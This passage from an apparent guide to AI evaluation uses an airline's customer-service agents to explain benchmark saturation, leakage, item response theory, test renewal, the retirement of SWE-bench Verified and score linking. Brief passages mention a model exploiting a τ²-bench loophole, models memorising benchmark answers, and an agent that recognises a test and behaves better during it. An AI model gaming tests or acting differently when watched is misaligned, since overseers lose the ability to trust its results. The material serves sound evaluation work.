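Discrimination and anti-saturation together contribute 0.27 to AIME's index and 0.24 to HumanEval's. Nearly all of the 97-place difference between the two benchmarks therefore comes from AIME's popularity. When Zhu and colleagues removed impact from the index, benchmarks moved by 11 places on average, and one moved by 66.

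A popular test is useful for comparing a new model with many published results. But popularity doesn't show whether a test can separate two agents, and a popular test may attract more tuning. The airline's private suite would get an impact score near zero however good it was. It would be fairer to report popularity separately from the health score.

The other two components can also mislead. If all the scores on a benchmark lie between 90% and 95%, a gap of more than 0.1 points counts as a difference between models. On 200 tasks, 0.1 points is less than one task, so any two unequal scores would count as different. Anti-saturation treats tasks that are impossible to pass as room for improvement.

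As a check, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks widely thought to be saturated with five still actively used at the frontier. The first group averaged 0.225 and the second 0.605. This is encouraging, but they chose the second group partly because recent reports still used those benchmarks, and the impact score also rewards such use.

### Finding the tasks that still separate agents

The airline can learn more by looking at individual tasks. Suppose each of the five agents attempts the 200 tasks once, and all five pass the same 145 and fail the same 8. Every difference in their scores then comes from the other 47 tasks.

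Removing the 153 tasks on which the agents agree would save money but wouldn't make the comparison more precise. If one agent passes 180 of the 200 tasks and another passes 184, the same four-task difference is 2 points on the full suite and 8.5 points on the remaining 47 tasks.

Some of the 47 may not separate good agents from worse ones at all. The frozen reference agent described earlier passed 60 of the tasks three times out of four. If five identical copies of it took the suite, they would disagree on about

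60 × (1 − 0.75⁵ − 0.25⁵) ≈ 46

tasks purely by chance. The airline therefore needs several trials of each task before it can tell which ones are useful.

A simple measure of how well a task separates agents is the pass rate of strong agents minus that of weak agents. If strong agents pass a rebooking task in 90% of trials and weak agents in 40%, the difference is 0.5, and the task separates them well. A difference near zero means that the task doesn't separate them. A clearly negative difference means that stronger agents do worse, which often points to a fault. The loophole that Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench could have had this effect, since only agents clever enough to find it could fail by using it. The airline should decide which agents are strong from their results on the other 199 tasks, so that the results on the task being checked don't affect the grouping.

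Item response theory, a method from educational testing, expresses the same idea as a curve:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates agents near that difficulty. One trial gives a²P(1 − P) of information about θ, which is greatest when the agent has a 50% chance of passing. At 95%, a trial gives about a fifth as much information, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth. If the tasks are equally sharp, the airline would therefore need about five tasks that its agents pass 95% of the time to learn as much as it would from one task that they pass half the time.

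Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, also account for leakage. In their model, a task is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems, and it loses value in proportion to how predictable its answer has become. Tasks that are too hard for every system are as unhelpful as those that are too easy. Because the model is theoretical, it explains why a fixed test set becomes less useful over time but doesn't predict how fast.

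Estimating the curves requires results from many agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) applied item response theory to 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks. An airline with five agents would do better with the simple subtraction.

### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

A drop in score on fresh tasks can reveal leakage, but the fresh tasks might simply be harder. To rule this out, the airline can add an agent whose model finished training before anybody wrote the old tasks. Suppose both agents take the 200 old tasks and 200 fresh ones:

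| | Old tasks | Fresh tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| Agent with an older model | 75% | 73% | 2 points |

The older model can't have trained on either set, so its 2-point drop suggests that the fresh tasks are slightly harder. The other 12 points of the new agent's drop could come from leakage or tuning. If the airline treats the four scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two drops runs from about 1 to 23 points. With 100 tasks in each set instead of 200, the interval would include zero.

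The comparison assumes that harder tasks would lower both agents' scores by the same amount. This may not be true when one agent scores near the maximum and the other is much weaker. The airline should also grade the two sets mixed together, so that a difference in grading isn't mistaken for leakage.

Rewording old tasks takes less work than writing 200 new ones. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword problems from three benchmarks without changing the answers, then tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One of them, Phi-4, answered 93.4% of the original school mathematics problems correctly. Its score fell to 38.2% when a problem counted only if the model answered the original and every rewording correctly.

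Memorising the original wording could cause such a drop, but the strict scoring may explain much of it. Problems had about 20 rewordings on average across the three benchmarks. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly would get all of them right only 36% of the time. Some rewordings may also have made the problems harder, and Thakur and colleagues relied on language models to check that the answers stayed the same.

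After rewording, weak models tended to have a net gain in correct answers, while strong models usually had a net loss. This is partly because strong models had fewer wrong answers to correct.

If the airline rewords its tasks, it should compare average scores before and after rewording, both for the old tasks and for a set of fresh ones. Leakage becomes a more likely explanation if rewording lowers scores much more on the old tasks than on the fresh ones. The airline should also change names, dates, amounts and booking numbers, because an agent might recognise these details even in a completely rewritten request.

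### Keeping a saturated set as a regression check or safety floor

A test set that can't separate the best agents may still detect a broken one. Zhu and colleagues suggest using saturated benchmarks as "basic sanity checks". Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as a good sign if the benchmark is valid and the models really have mastered its tasks.

High scores even make a regression check more sensitive. By the formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 745 independent trials on each side. Detecting a fall from 99% to 94% takes only about 227, because the results of an agent that nearly always passes vary less by chance.

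The airline could move the 145 tasks that every recent agent passes into a regression set, after checking with repeated trials that the agents pass them reliably. The remaining tasks and some harder ones would form a capability set. The airline should report the two scores separately, because averaging them would make an improvement on the hard tasks look smaller, and that improvement could hide a new fault in basic bookings.

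The airline can check the regression set with the planted faults it already has. If it removes the refund tool and the agent still passes, the set has a gap or a lenient grader. Leaked answers matter less for this kind of fault, because an agent that remembers the right amount still can't issue a refund without a working tool.

The same reasoning applies to a safety floor, a minimum that every agent must meet before release. The airline might require each candidate to pass all 30 tests that involve children who travel alone. If every candidate passes, the tests don't help the airline choose between them, but they would still keep out a later agent that failed. Leakage matters more here because an agent that has memorised the 30 conversations, or that recognises a test and behaves better during it, could pass and still leave a child stranded. The airline should therefore vary these tests even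 if agents have scored 100% on them for years.

### METR's time horizons

Frontier models have recently come close to exhausting a test set used by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less.

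By March 2026, the suite used to estimate models' time horizons was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks of that length. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper limit was more than five times the estimate because the model failed too few tasks to locate that length precisely. The suite could show that Opus 4.6 was very capable but could hardly distinguish it from a model with a time horizon several times as long.

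Adding tasks to a test suite changes what it measures as well as extending it. When METR revised its suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

Longer tasks are not always harder for AI. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with length. If a test set's tasks all fall between 2 and 30 minutes, they could be nearly equally difficult even if their lengths vary widely.

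METR published a further update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks keep a suite useful only for a limited time. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, models will take about six months to catch up with a suite whose longest tasks are four times their current time horizon.

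Some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models can still improve on such tasks, but no program can check the answers, so the results depend on human graders.

Hard tasks are also expensive, even when the answers are easy to check, because people have to complete them first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. An airline's hardest requests are much shorter, but they can also be difficult to turn into tests. Once its AI agents handle every routine refund, the cases that still separate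 them may be disputed compensation claims, on which experienced staff disagree.

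## Deciding when to renew the tests and keeping results comparable

The airline may need to renew its test suite when scores go flat, when it adds a tool or changes its policy, or when it discovers that a model has trained on the old tasks. It has to decide when to check whether the suite needs renewing, and how to compare scores from before and after a renewal.

### Calendar, event and threshold

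A team can renew its tests on fixed dates, after certain events, or when a meta-metric crosses a limit. Each method finds some problems late:

| Trigger | Example | What it catches late |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Review the suite every September | Anything that goes wrong soon after a review |
| Event | Review after a new tool, a new model, a changed policy or a serious incident | Gradual changes, and changes that nobody announces |
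| Threshold | Add tasks when coverage falls below 90% | Problems too small to cross the limit, and problems the metric doesn't measure |

If the airline reviews its tests on a fixed schedule, a problem that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for half the interval between reviews on average. If its agent handles a million requests a year, it will handle an average of about 500,000 before a yearly review finds the problem, or about 125,000 with quarterly reviews.

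Event triggers allow a faster response. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes running a frozen regression suite automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the search system or a major part of the underlying documents changes. If the policy has changed, rerunning the suite isn't enough, because some of the old tasks may now require the wrong answer. Event triggers also miss unannounced supplier updates and slow changes in what customers ask for.

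A threshold can catch slow changes only once they are large enough. Suppose the tests reach all 60 of the airline's policy rules, and the airline then adds new rules without writing tests for them. Coverage doesn't fall below 90% until the seventh new rule (60/67), even if the first was an important one, such as a rule on children travelling alone. Thresholds also cause false alarms. If the airline checks six metrics every quarter, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.95²⁴).

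No study seems to have established a renewal interval that suits every suite. Fan and colleagues, who compared successive generations of chat models, declined to recommend one. Some coding benchmarks have gone from hard to nearly solved within a year, while a set of basic booking tasks could remain a good regression check for much longer. It makes sense to combine the three triggers, using events for known changes, thresholds for gradual ones and a calendar for anything the other two miss.

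### A remedy for each signal

| Signal | Remedy | What to do about old scores |
|---|---|---|
| No trial reaches a listed behaviour | Add tasks | Keep reporting the old tasks separately |
| Correct work fails, or incomplete work passes | Repair or remove the task | Rerun the agents on repaired tasks, and recalculate totals without removed ones |
| The grader's verdicts on stored transcripts have shifted | Recalibrate the grader | Regrade the old transcripts |
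| Agents have learned the answers | Replace the tasks | Mark the affected scores as too high |
| No plausible result would change a decision | Retire the set | Archive the tasks and transcripts |

The wrong remedy can hide the problem. If a lenient grader has pushed the pass rate up to 95%, harder tasks might bring it back to 85%. The suite would seem to work again, but the grader would still be marking failed attempts as passes.

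Before retiring a set, the airline should write down which decisions depend on it and what result would change each one. A saturated set may still be worth keeping to catch regressions.

### The criteria in *Deprecating Benchmarks*

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven criteria for deciding when people should stop using all or part of a benchmark. The middle column applies them to the airline:

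| Criterion | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Every serious candidate scores about 94% | Not specified |
| Contamination | A model has trained on the tasks | Often partial deprecation |
| Statistical bias | Nearly every customer in the refund tasks qualifies, so an agent that always pays does well | Often partial deprecation |
| Annotation errors | Some tasks give the wrong refund amount | Depends on how many there are |
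| Task obsolescence | The tasks concern a lounge scheme that has closed | Usually full deprecation |
| Invalidated assumptions | Every task contains one request, but customers now make several at once | Usually full deprecation |
| Semantic drift | "Flexible fare" now means something different | Not specified |

Partial deprecation means updating the benchmark and keeping the parts that still work.

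The process has three phases. First, people assess the benchmark by checking it against the criteria at regular intervals and asking its users for feedback. They then write a report that names the affected version, gives the reasons and timetable, lists any alternative and explains how to interpret old results. Finally, they announce the decision where the benchmark first appeared and notify important users directly.

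San Joaquin and colleagues would also let regulators or industry groups deprecate a benchmark if its developers have abandoned it or refuse to act. Developers could appeal through a process that includes a named contact and a deadline for an answer, and they could propose partial deprecation instead.

The paper sets no numerical thresholds, which it calls beyond its scope. It compares the criteria to case law, in which people work out the details through precedent. Leaving the thresholds open is reasonable because the right number depends on what it applies to. The paper cites a finding that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, contained errors, compared with 57% of the virology questions examined. A 10% limit on errors would remove virology if applied to each subject, but would keep every subject if applied to the benchmark as a whole.

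But without thresholds, a team can keep a flattering test by arguing that the test's problems aren't yet serious enough. San Joaquin and colleagues themselves point out that AI companies have little incentive to drop benchmarks on which their models do well. The airline should therefore set its own thresholds before it sees the results.

The paper includes a partly fictional report that withdraws faulty tasks from SWE-bench as of November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. Three months after that date, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

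### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or a request for a change from an open-source project, then runs hidden tests on the model's code. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

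It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a specific detail, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

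That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If all 82 were impossible and the other tasks were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best model's. But the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit, because o3 had done better on those. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient, since models usually pass tasks with lenient tests.

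OpenAI also found leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly after only a short hint. OpenAI did not estimate how much the leaked answers had raised the models' scores.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI reported no comparable audit of the new benchmark's tasks.

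In July, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were too lenient or because it had memorised the answers.

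OpenAI replaced a benchmark with leaked answers and faulty tasks with another that had fewer leaks but many faulty tasks. An airline replacing its test set should check the new one for every kind of fault, including those that weren't reasons for retiring the old one.

Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version in October 2026 (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*). They fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 tasks they fixed or discarded are far more than 30% of the original set, partly because many repairs only corrected files used in grading.

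Their rules for repairs would also suit an airline. If a test checked something that the instructions didn't mention, they could add it to the instructions, but they never changed a test to match the instructions. If the test itself was wrong, they discarded the task. After each repair from the engineers' review, a second engineer who had not seen the original solution had to pass the task using the new instructions. The engineers also rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks flagged by the last audits, so a team shouldn't remove a task just because an automated check has flagged it.

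After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). The benchmark was much more accurate but could hardly separate the best models. It still separated weaker systems, which scored as low as 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks couldn't separate the top four systems.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that AI companies have kept publishing scores on both older benchmarks, sometimes with a footnote about memorisation. It also notes that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other people can't recalculate old scores using only the tasks that OpenAI considered sound. The airline should record every task it removes and why, so that it can recalculate its own agents' old scores without those tasks.

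In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of retiring a benchmark as soon as its scores flatten. They found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts in the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. Most of these had been hard to notice earlier because weaker agents never got far enough to reach them. On the repaired version, the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%, but scores differed widely between agent harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one and 51.3% with another. A test set that no longer helps in choosing a model can therefore still help in choosing the software around it.

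### Changing over to a new set

When the airline replaces most of its tasks, it can keep its results interpretable by following these steps:

1. Save a working copy of the old set, including its grader, flight database and server settings.
2. Have employees who didn't write the new tasks attempt them, and repair any task that rejects correct work.
3. Run both sets during the same weeks on the same agents. These should include the frozen reference agent, the agent in service, and at least one weaker and one stronger agent.
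4. Include 40 anchor tasks from the old set in the new one, and hide them from the agent's developers.
5. Give the new set a new version number, publish both scores for the changeover date, and start a new line on the chart instead of extending the old one.
6. Keep running the old set for the next two releases, in case the new one turns out to have a serious fault.

Suppose the frozen reference agent scores 90% on the old set and 72% on the new one:

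| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| 40 anchor tasks | 36 passed | 36 passed |
| Other 160 tasks | 144 passed | 108 passed |
| All 200 tasks | 90% | 72% |

The agent is the same in both columns, so the 18-point drop comes from the tests. The steady result on the anchor tasks suggests that the grader and the server haven't changed either. If the agent had passed only 30 anchor tasks in the second run, the airline would have needed to check the testing software for a fault before attributing the drop to the new tasks.

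The drop doesn't prove that the new tasks are harder in general. If developers had tuned the reference agent to the old tasks before freezing it, its old score would be inflated, and that would explain part of the drop. Chance also affects the drop. With one trial per task, the margin of error is roughly 7.5 points either way if the airline treats the tasks as a sample of what customers ask.

A year later, a new agent scores 78% on the new set. If the frozen agent still scores 72% on that set, the new agent is 6 points better. A manager who compares 78% with the old 90% might wrongly think the airline's agents have become worse.

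### Linking old and new scores

The airline can't reliably estimate what the new agent would have scored on the old set by adding 18 points to its 78%. That gives 96%, but the same method would give an agent that scores 85% on the new set an impossible 103% on the old one.

Using odds avoids this problem. The frozen agent's odds of passing are 90 to 10 (9) on the old set and 72 to 28 (about 2.57) on the new one, so its odds on the old set are 3.5 times as high. The new agent's odds on the new set are 78 to 22 (about 3.55). Multiplying these by 3.5 gives about 12.4, which corresponds to a score of about 93% on the old set. The method still assumes that changing the tests multiplied every agent's odds by the same amount.

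Results from the coding company Cognition show how badly that assumption can fail. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of the same six models on two versions of its benchmark, including these three:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |

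Using odds doesn't solve the problem here, because the odds fell by a factor of 1.4 for Opus 5.5 and 3.2 for SWE-2. SWE-2 also dropped from third to last among the six models. An airline that had measured the change with Opus 5.5 alone would have badly misjudged what SWE-2's new score meant.

Educational testing has long faced the same problem, since each year's exam has different questions. Testers link two exams by putting some of the same questions in both, or by giving both to the same people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the second method is much easier with AI models, because every model can take every test.

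The simplest form of item response theory, the Rasch model, treats all tasks as equally sharp (a = 1 in the earlier formula). The chance of passing then depends only on θ − b, the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. If a team adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same, so each test has its own arbitrary zero point. Versions of the theory that let tasks differ in how sharply they separate agents also have an arbitrary unit. As *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains, converting from one scale to the other then takes two constants:

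θ_old = Aθ_new + B.

In the Rasch model A is 1, and the anchor tasks determine B. Suppose the airline fixes the average difficulty of each task set at zero. The anchor tasks have an average difficulty of 0 on the old scale and −1.25 on the new one, because they are easier than most of the new tasks. The airline must add 1.25 to abilities on the new scale to convert them to the old scale. An agent that passes 78% of tasks of average difficulty in the new set has an ability of 1.27 on the new scale and 2.52 on the old one. It should pass about 93% of tasks of average difficulty in the old set, which matches the result calculated from the odds.

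The team can also calculate the difficulty of each new task while holding the anchor tasks at their old values. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues do this in *Growing Pains* whenever they add a dataset to a collection of benchmarks.

These methods depend on several assumptions:

- The anchor tasks haven't become easier or harder. If their answers leak, new agents will pass more of them, and the calculation will mistake this for greater ability. This is the main reason to keep them secret.
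- The agents' abilities are within the range that the anchor tasks can measure. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a task as an anchor only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. It warns that even these anchors may fail to locate a model outside the range of the reference models.
- Both sets measure the same ability. If the old tasks mostly test knowledge of the fare rules and the new ones mostly test patience with angry customers, no formula can convert one score into the other.
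- The anchor tasks don't favour one kind of agent.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tested the last assumption on five public benchmarks. It compared rankings on all the questions with rankings on the half that least favoured particular families of models. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families with scores within one point of each other changed order, compared with 11% to 25% for comparable random selections of questions. The fifth benchmark showed no such difference.

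Reliably linking scores on the old and new versions of a suite also requires many AI systems tested on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its time-horizon suite. When the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a constant adjustment would not have worked well. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a constant adjustment would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores.

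With only four or five agents, the airline should treat a converted score as a rough estimate for use in a chart. To decide whether to release an agent, it should run both that agent and the current one on the same set of tests.

### Continuous renewal

Some teams renew their tests continuously. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, for example, keep collecting recent problems from open-source projects, so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate tests from documents in which developers describe what they want. The paper applies this to an agent that moves a company's services from one platform to another, a task whose requirements keep changing. An airline could similarly have a model write new refund tasks whenever its refund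 policy changes.

Real failures are a third source of tests. Zhou recommends turning successful attacks on a system into permanent regression tests. After an agent strands a child at an airport, the airline could recreate the conversation, vary the details and run it before every release.

The main drawback of renewing the tests is that results become harder to compare. If all the tasks change every month, a fall in the score from 90% to 86% could mean that the agent got worse or that the new tasks are harder. Linking each month's results to the next helps, but the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of four links has a standard error of 4 points (2 × √4), and a chain of twelve has one of about 7.

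New tasks may also be faulty. Nobody has yet seen how a strong agent handles them, and a test generated from an outdated policy will fail an agent that gives the right answer. The airline can run new tasks for a month and have a person read some of the transcripts before adding the tasks to the score.

A set built from past failures has a different bias. Suppose the airline turns 20 failed conversations into tests, and the agent normally handles each of these situations correctly three times out of four. On the next run, the agent will pass about 15 of the 20 even if nobody has fixed anything, and the team could easily credit its latest prompt with the improvement. The team should run each new test several times on the version that failed before trying the repaired one.

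Over the years, a test set built from past incidents also fills up with problems the airline already knows about. If most of those incidents involved refunds, most of the tests will too, and a new kind of failure in seat changes may go unnoticed. It would be better to keep separate scores for a fixed core of tasks, a changing set of new tasks and a set of past incidents.

### A renewal calendar for the airline

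The thresholds in this calendar are choices rather than research findings. An airline with more traffic, less money or a more dangerous service could reasonably choose others.

| When | What the airline checks | Chosen threshold and remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new tool or policy rule goes live | Rules that the tests reach | Add tasks unless the tests reach all 10 severe rules and 45 of the 50 ordinary ones | Missing a severe rule could strand a child, while five ordinary rules can wait until the next quarter |
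| Before a new model goes live | Transcripts of tasks that the old agent passed and the new one fails | Repair a task after one confirmed case of correct work that failed | The SWE-Bench Pro engineers spent only about two hours per flagged task |
| Within a week of a serious incident | Whether a test reproduces the failure | Add tasks after a single incident | One stranded child costs far more than writing the tests |
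| When a task appears online or a model recites it | That task and others from the same source | Replace a task after one confirmed leak | Nobody can tell how much the leak has raised its pass rate |
| January, April, July, October | The frozen reference agent, with five trials of each task | Investigate a change of 3 points | Chance alone would cause this in about one check in 200 |
| January, April, July, October | The grader's verdicts on the 200 stored transcripts | Recalibrate if it passes 10 more of the 100 agreed failures | This would raise a 90% pass rate by about 1 point |
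| March, September | 400 recent conversations | Extend the behaviour list if the chance of a new type exceeds 5% | At a million requests a year, that means 50,000 unfamiliar requests |
| March, September | The planted faults | Add a task or repair a grader if the suite misses any fault it used to catch | With only 18 faults, a percentage would be too coarse |
| September | Scores of the latest candidates | Write a harder set after two rounds with no clear difference | After one round, the candidates may simply be equally good |
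| September | The age of the tasks | Replace the 40 oldest non-anchor tasks even if every other check is clean | This removes some leaked tasks that nobody has noticed and leaves 160 for comparison |

Suppose the airline follows the calendar for a year. In February it adds a tool for issuing vouchers, so it writes tasks for the new tool before customers can use it. In April the grader passes 14 more of the stored failures than it did in January. The airline corrects the grader's instructions and regrades the transcripts from both quarters. This lowers the reported pass rate but requires no new tasks.

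In September, the candidates all score between 93% and 95% for the second round in a row. The team writes a harder set in October, has employees attempt the tasks in November, and runs both sets in December and January. In February, it starts a new line on the chart for the harder set. The frozen reference agent's score of 72% is the first point, and a note records that the same agent scored 90% on the old set.

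## Judging whether the evaluation function still works

A well-kept test suite is useful to the airline only if its results match what happens to customers and if managers act on them. Both depend on the evaluation function, meaning the people, procedures and tools the airline uses to test its agents and apply the results. Failures in real use are the best evidence of how well the evaluation function works.

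### Reviewing escaped failures

An escaped failure is one found in real use that the evaluation had not reported before release. The airline should review these alongside failures that the evaluation did report but somebody accepted, since both kinds reached customers. Each incident belongs to one of three classes:

| Class | What happened before release | What may need repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | No trial reached the behaviour under similar conditions | The behaviour list, or the tests for items on it |
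| Tested but passed | A trial reached the behaviour and passed | The grader, the number of trials or the realism of the test |
| Reported but overruled | A test failed or a person gave a warning, and the release went ahead | The pass mark, the reports to managers or the testers' authority |

The review has six steps:

1. Save the customer's transcript and the version of the agent. Retrieve the suite, its results and the release record as they stood on the day of release, because somebody may have added a test since.
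2. Describe the failure as a behaviour, such as "refunds the wrong card", rather than by its consequence, such as "customer complained".
3. Search the release record for a failed test or a written warning about that behaviour. If there is one, the incident was reported but overruled.
4. Otherwise, look for a trial that reached the behaviour. If there is none, the incident was not tested.
5. If a trial did reach it, the incident was tested but passed. Read the stored transcript and rerun the task about ten times, to find out whether the grader missed the fault, the agent got lucky or the test conditions differed from real ones.
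6. Write down the repair and the name of the person responsible for it.

Two people who neither wrote the tests nor approved the release should classify each incident separately.

The third class includes failed tasks that nobody read. When the airline's agent passes 90% of its tasks, it still fails 20, and a manager who sees only the percentage may not know which ones. That manager needs a better report. If the manager saw the failures and released the agent anyway, a stricter rule may be needed instead. Overruling a test isn't always a mistake, because whoever decides to put a system into use also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, as Richard and colleagues point out.

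### A sample of 20 incidents

Suppose the airline draws 20 incidents at random from a year's complaints:

| Class | Incidents | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 11 | 7 situations missing from the behaviour list, 4 on the list without a test |
| Tested but passed | 6 | 3 lenient verdicts, 2 lucky trials, 1 unrealistic test database |
| Reported but overruled | 3 | 2 failed tasks hidden by the overall pass rate, 1 dismissed warning |

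The airline would probably start with the behaviour list, which accounts for seven incidents. The individual repairs are more useful than the percentages, which are imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of untested failures runs from 34% to 74%, so a drop from 11 such failures to 8 the following year would mean little.

The sample also leaves out every failure that nobody complained about. Customers will probably notice if the agent charges them twice, but if it wrongly refuses them a refund, they may believe the refusal is correct. Customers are especially likely to miss the failures that the grader misses, because the agent's message looks correct.

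Suppose customers complain about 22% of the untested failures, 6% of those that passed the tests and 30% of those that managers had accepted. The 11, 6 and 3 complaints then represent about 50, 100 and 10 failures. The failures that passed the tests make up 30% of the complaints but 63% of all failures, so the airline should start with its grader instead of its behaviour list.

To estimate how many failures complaints miss, the airline can have people check the 400 recent conversations it already collects twice a year. Suppose they find 72 failures, and customers had complained about 9 of them. Customers then complain about roughly one failure in eight, with a 95% interval from 7% to 22%. The airline should classify these 72 failures as well.

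The number of known incidents can also rise because the airline has started looking harder, or fall because customers have stopped complaining. A manager who rewards a low count may encourage staff to stop looking. The share of randomly sampled conversations that contain a failure is a safer measure, because it doesn't depend on who complains.

### Whether the results change decisions

For every release, the airline can record what it planned to do before seeing the test results and what it did afterwards. Suppose it tested 12 versions in a year and released them all as planned. If each had a one-in-five chance of a fault serious enough to stop its release, the chance that all 12 were sound would be about 7% (0.8¹²). Either the versions were better than that, the tests missed faults, or managers ignored the results.

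A drill can help distinguish these explanations. An outsider plants a serious fault in a release candidate and tells only one senior person, who can stop the release before the fault reaches customers. If the tests detect the fault and the release still goes ahead, the problem is how the airline makes decisions.

### Comparing predicted failure rates with observed ones

A test suite's results imply how often the agent will fail in use, and the airline can check that prediction. Weighted by traffic, the results implied that the agent would fail 13% of requests. It failed in 72 of the 400 conversations, or 18%. The standard error is 3.0 percentage points for the prediction and 1.9 for the observed rate, so the 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −2 to +12. Because that interval includes zero, the prediction may still have been right.

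The comparison works only if the airline writes down the prediction before release and defines failure the same way for the tests and the real conversations. If an automated grader judged the tests and people judged the conversations, part of the difference could come from the grading. Comparing bookings, changes and refunds separately also helps, because an underestimate for one could cancel out an overestimate for another.

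The most detailed published work on such predictions is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026), which describes how to replay real conversations with a new model. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply from each and have the new model write another. A grading model then counts each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the same grading model counts misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

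OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The other predictions were retrospective. Across all the predictions, the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a prediction of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

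The simulation was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

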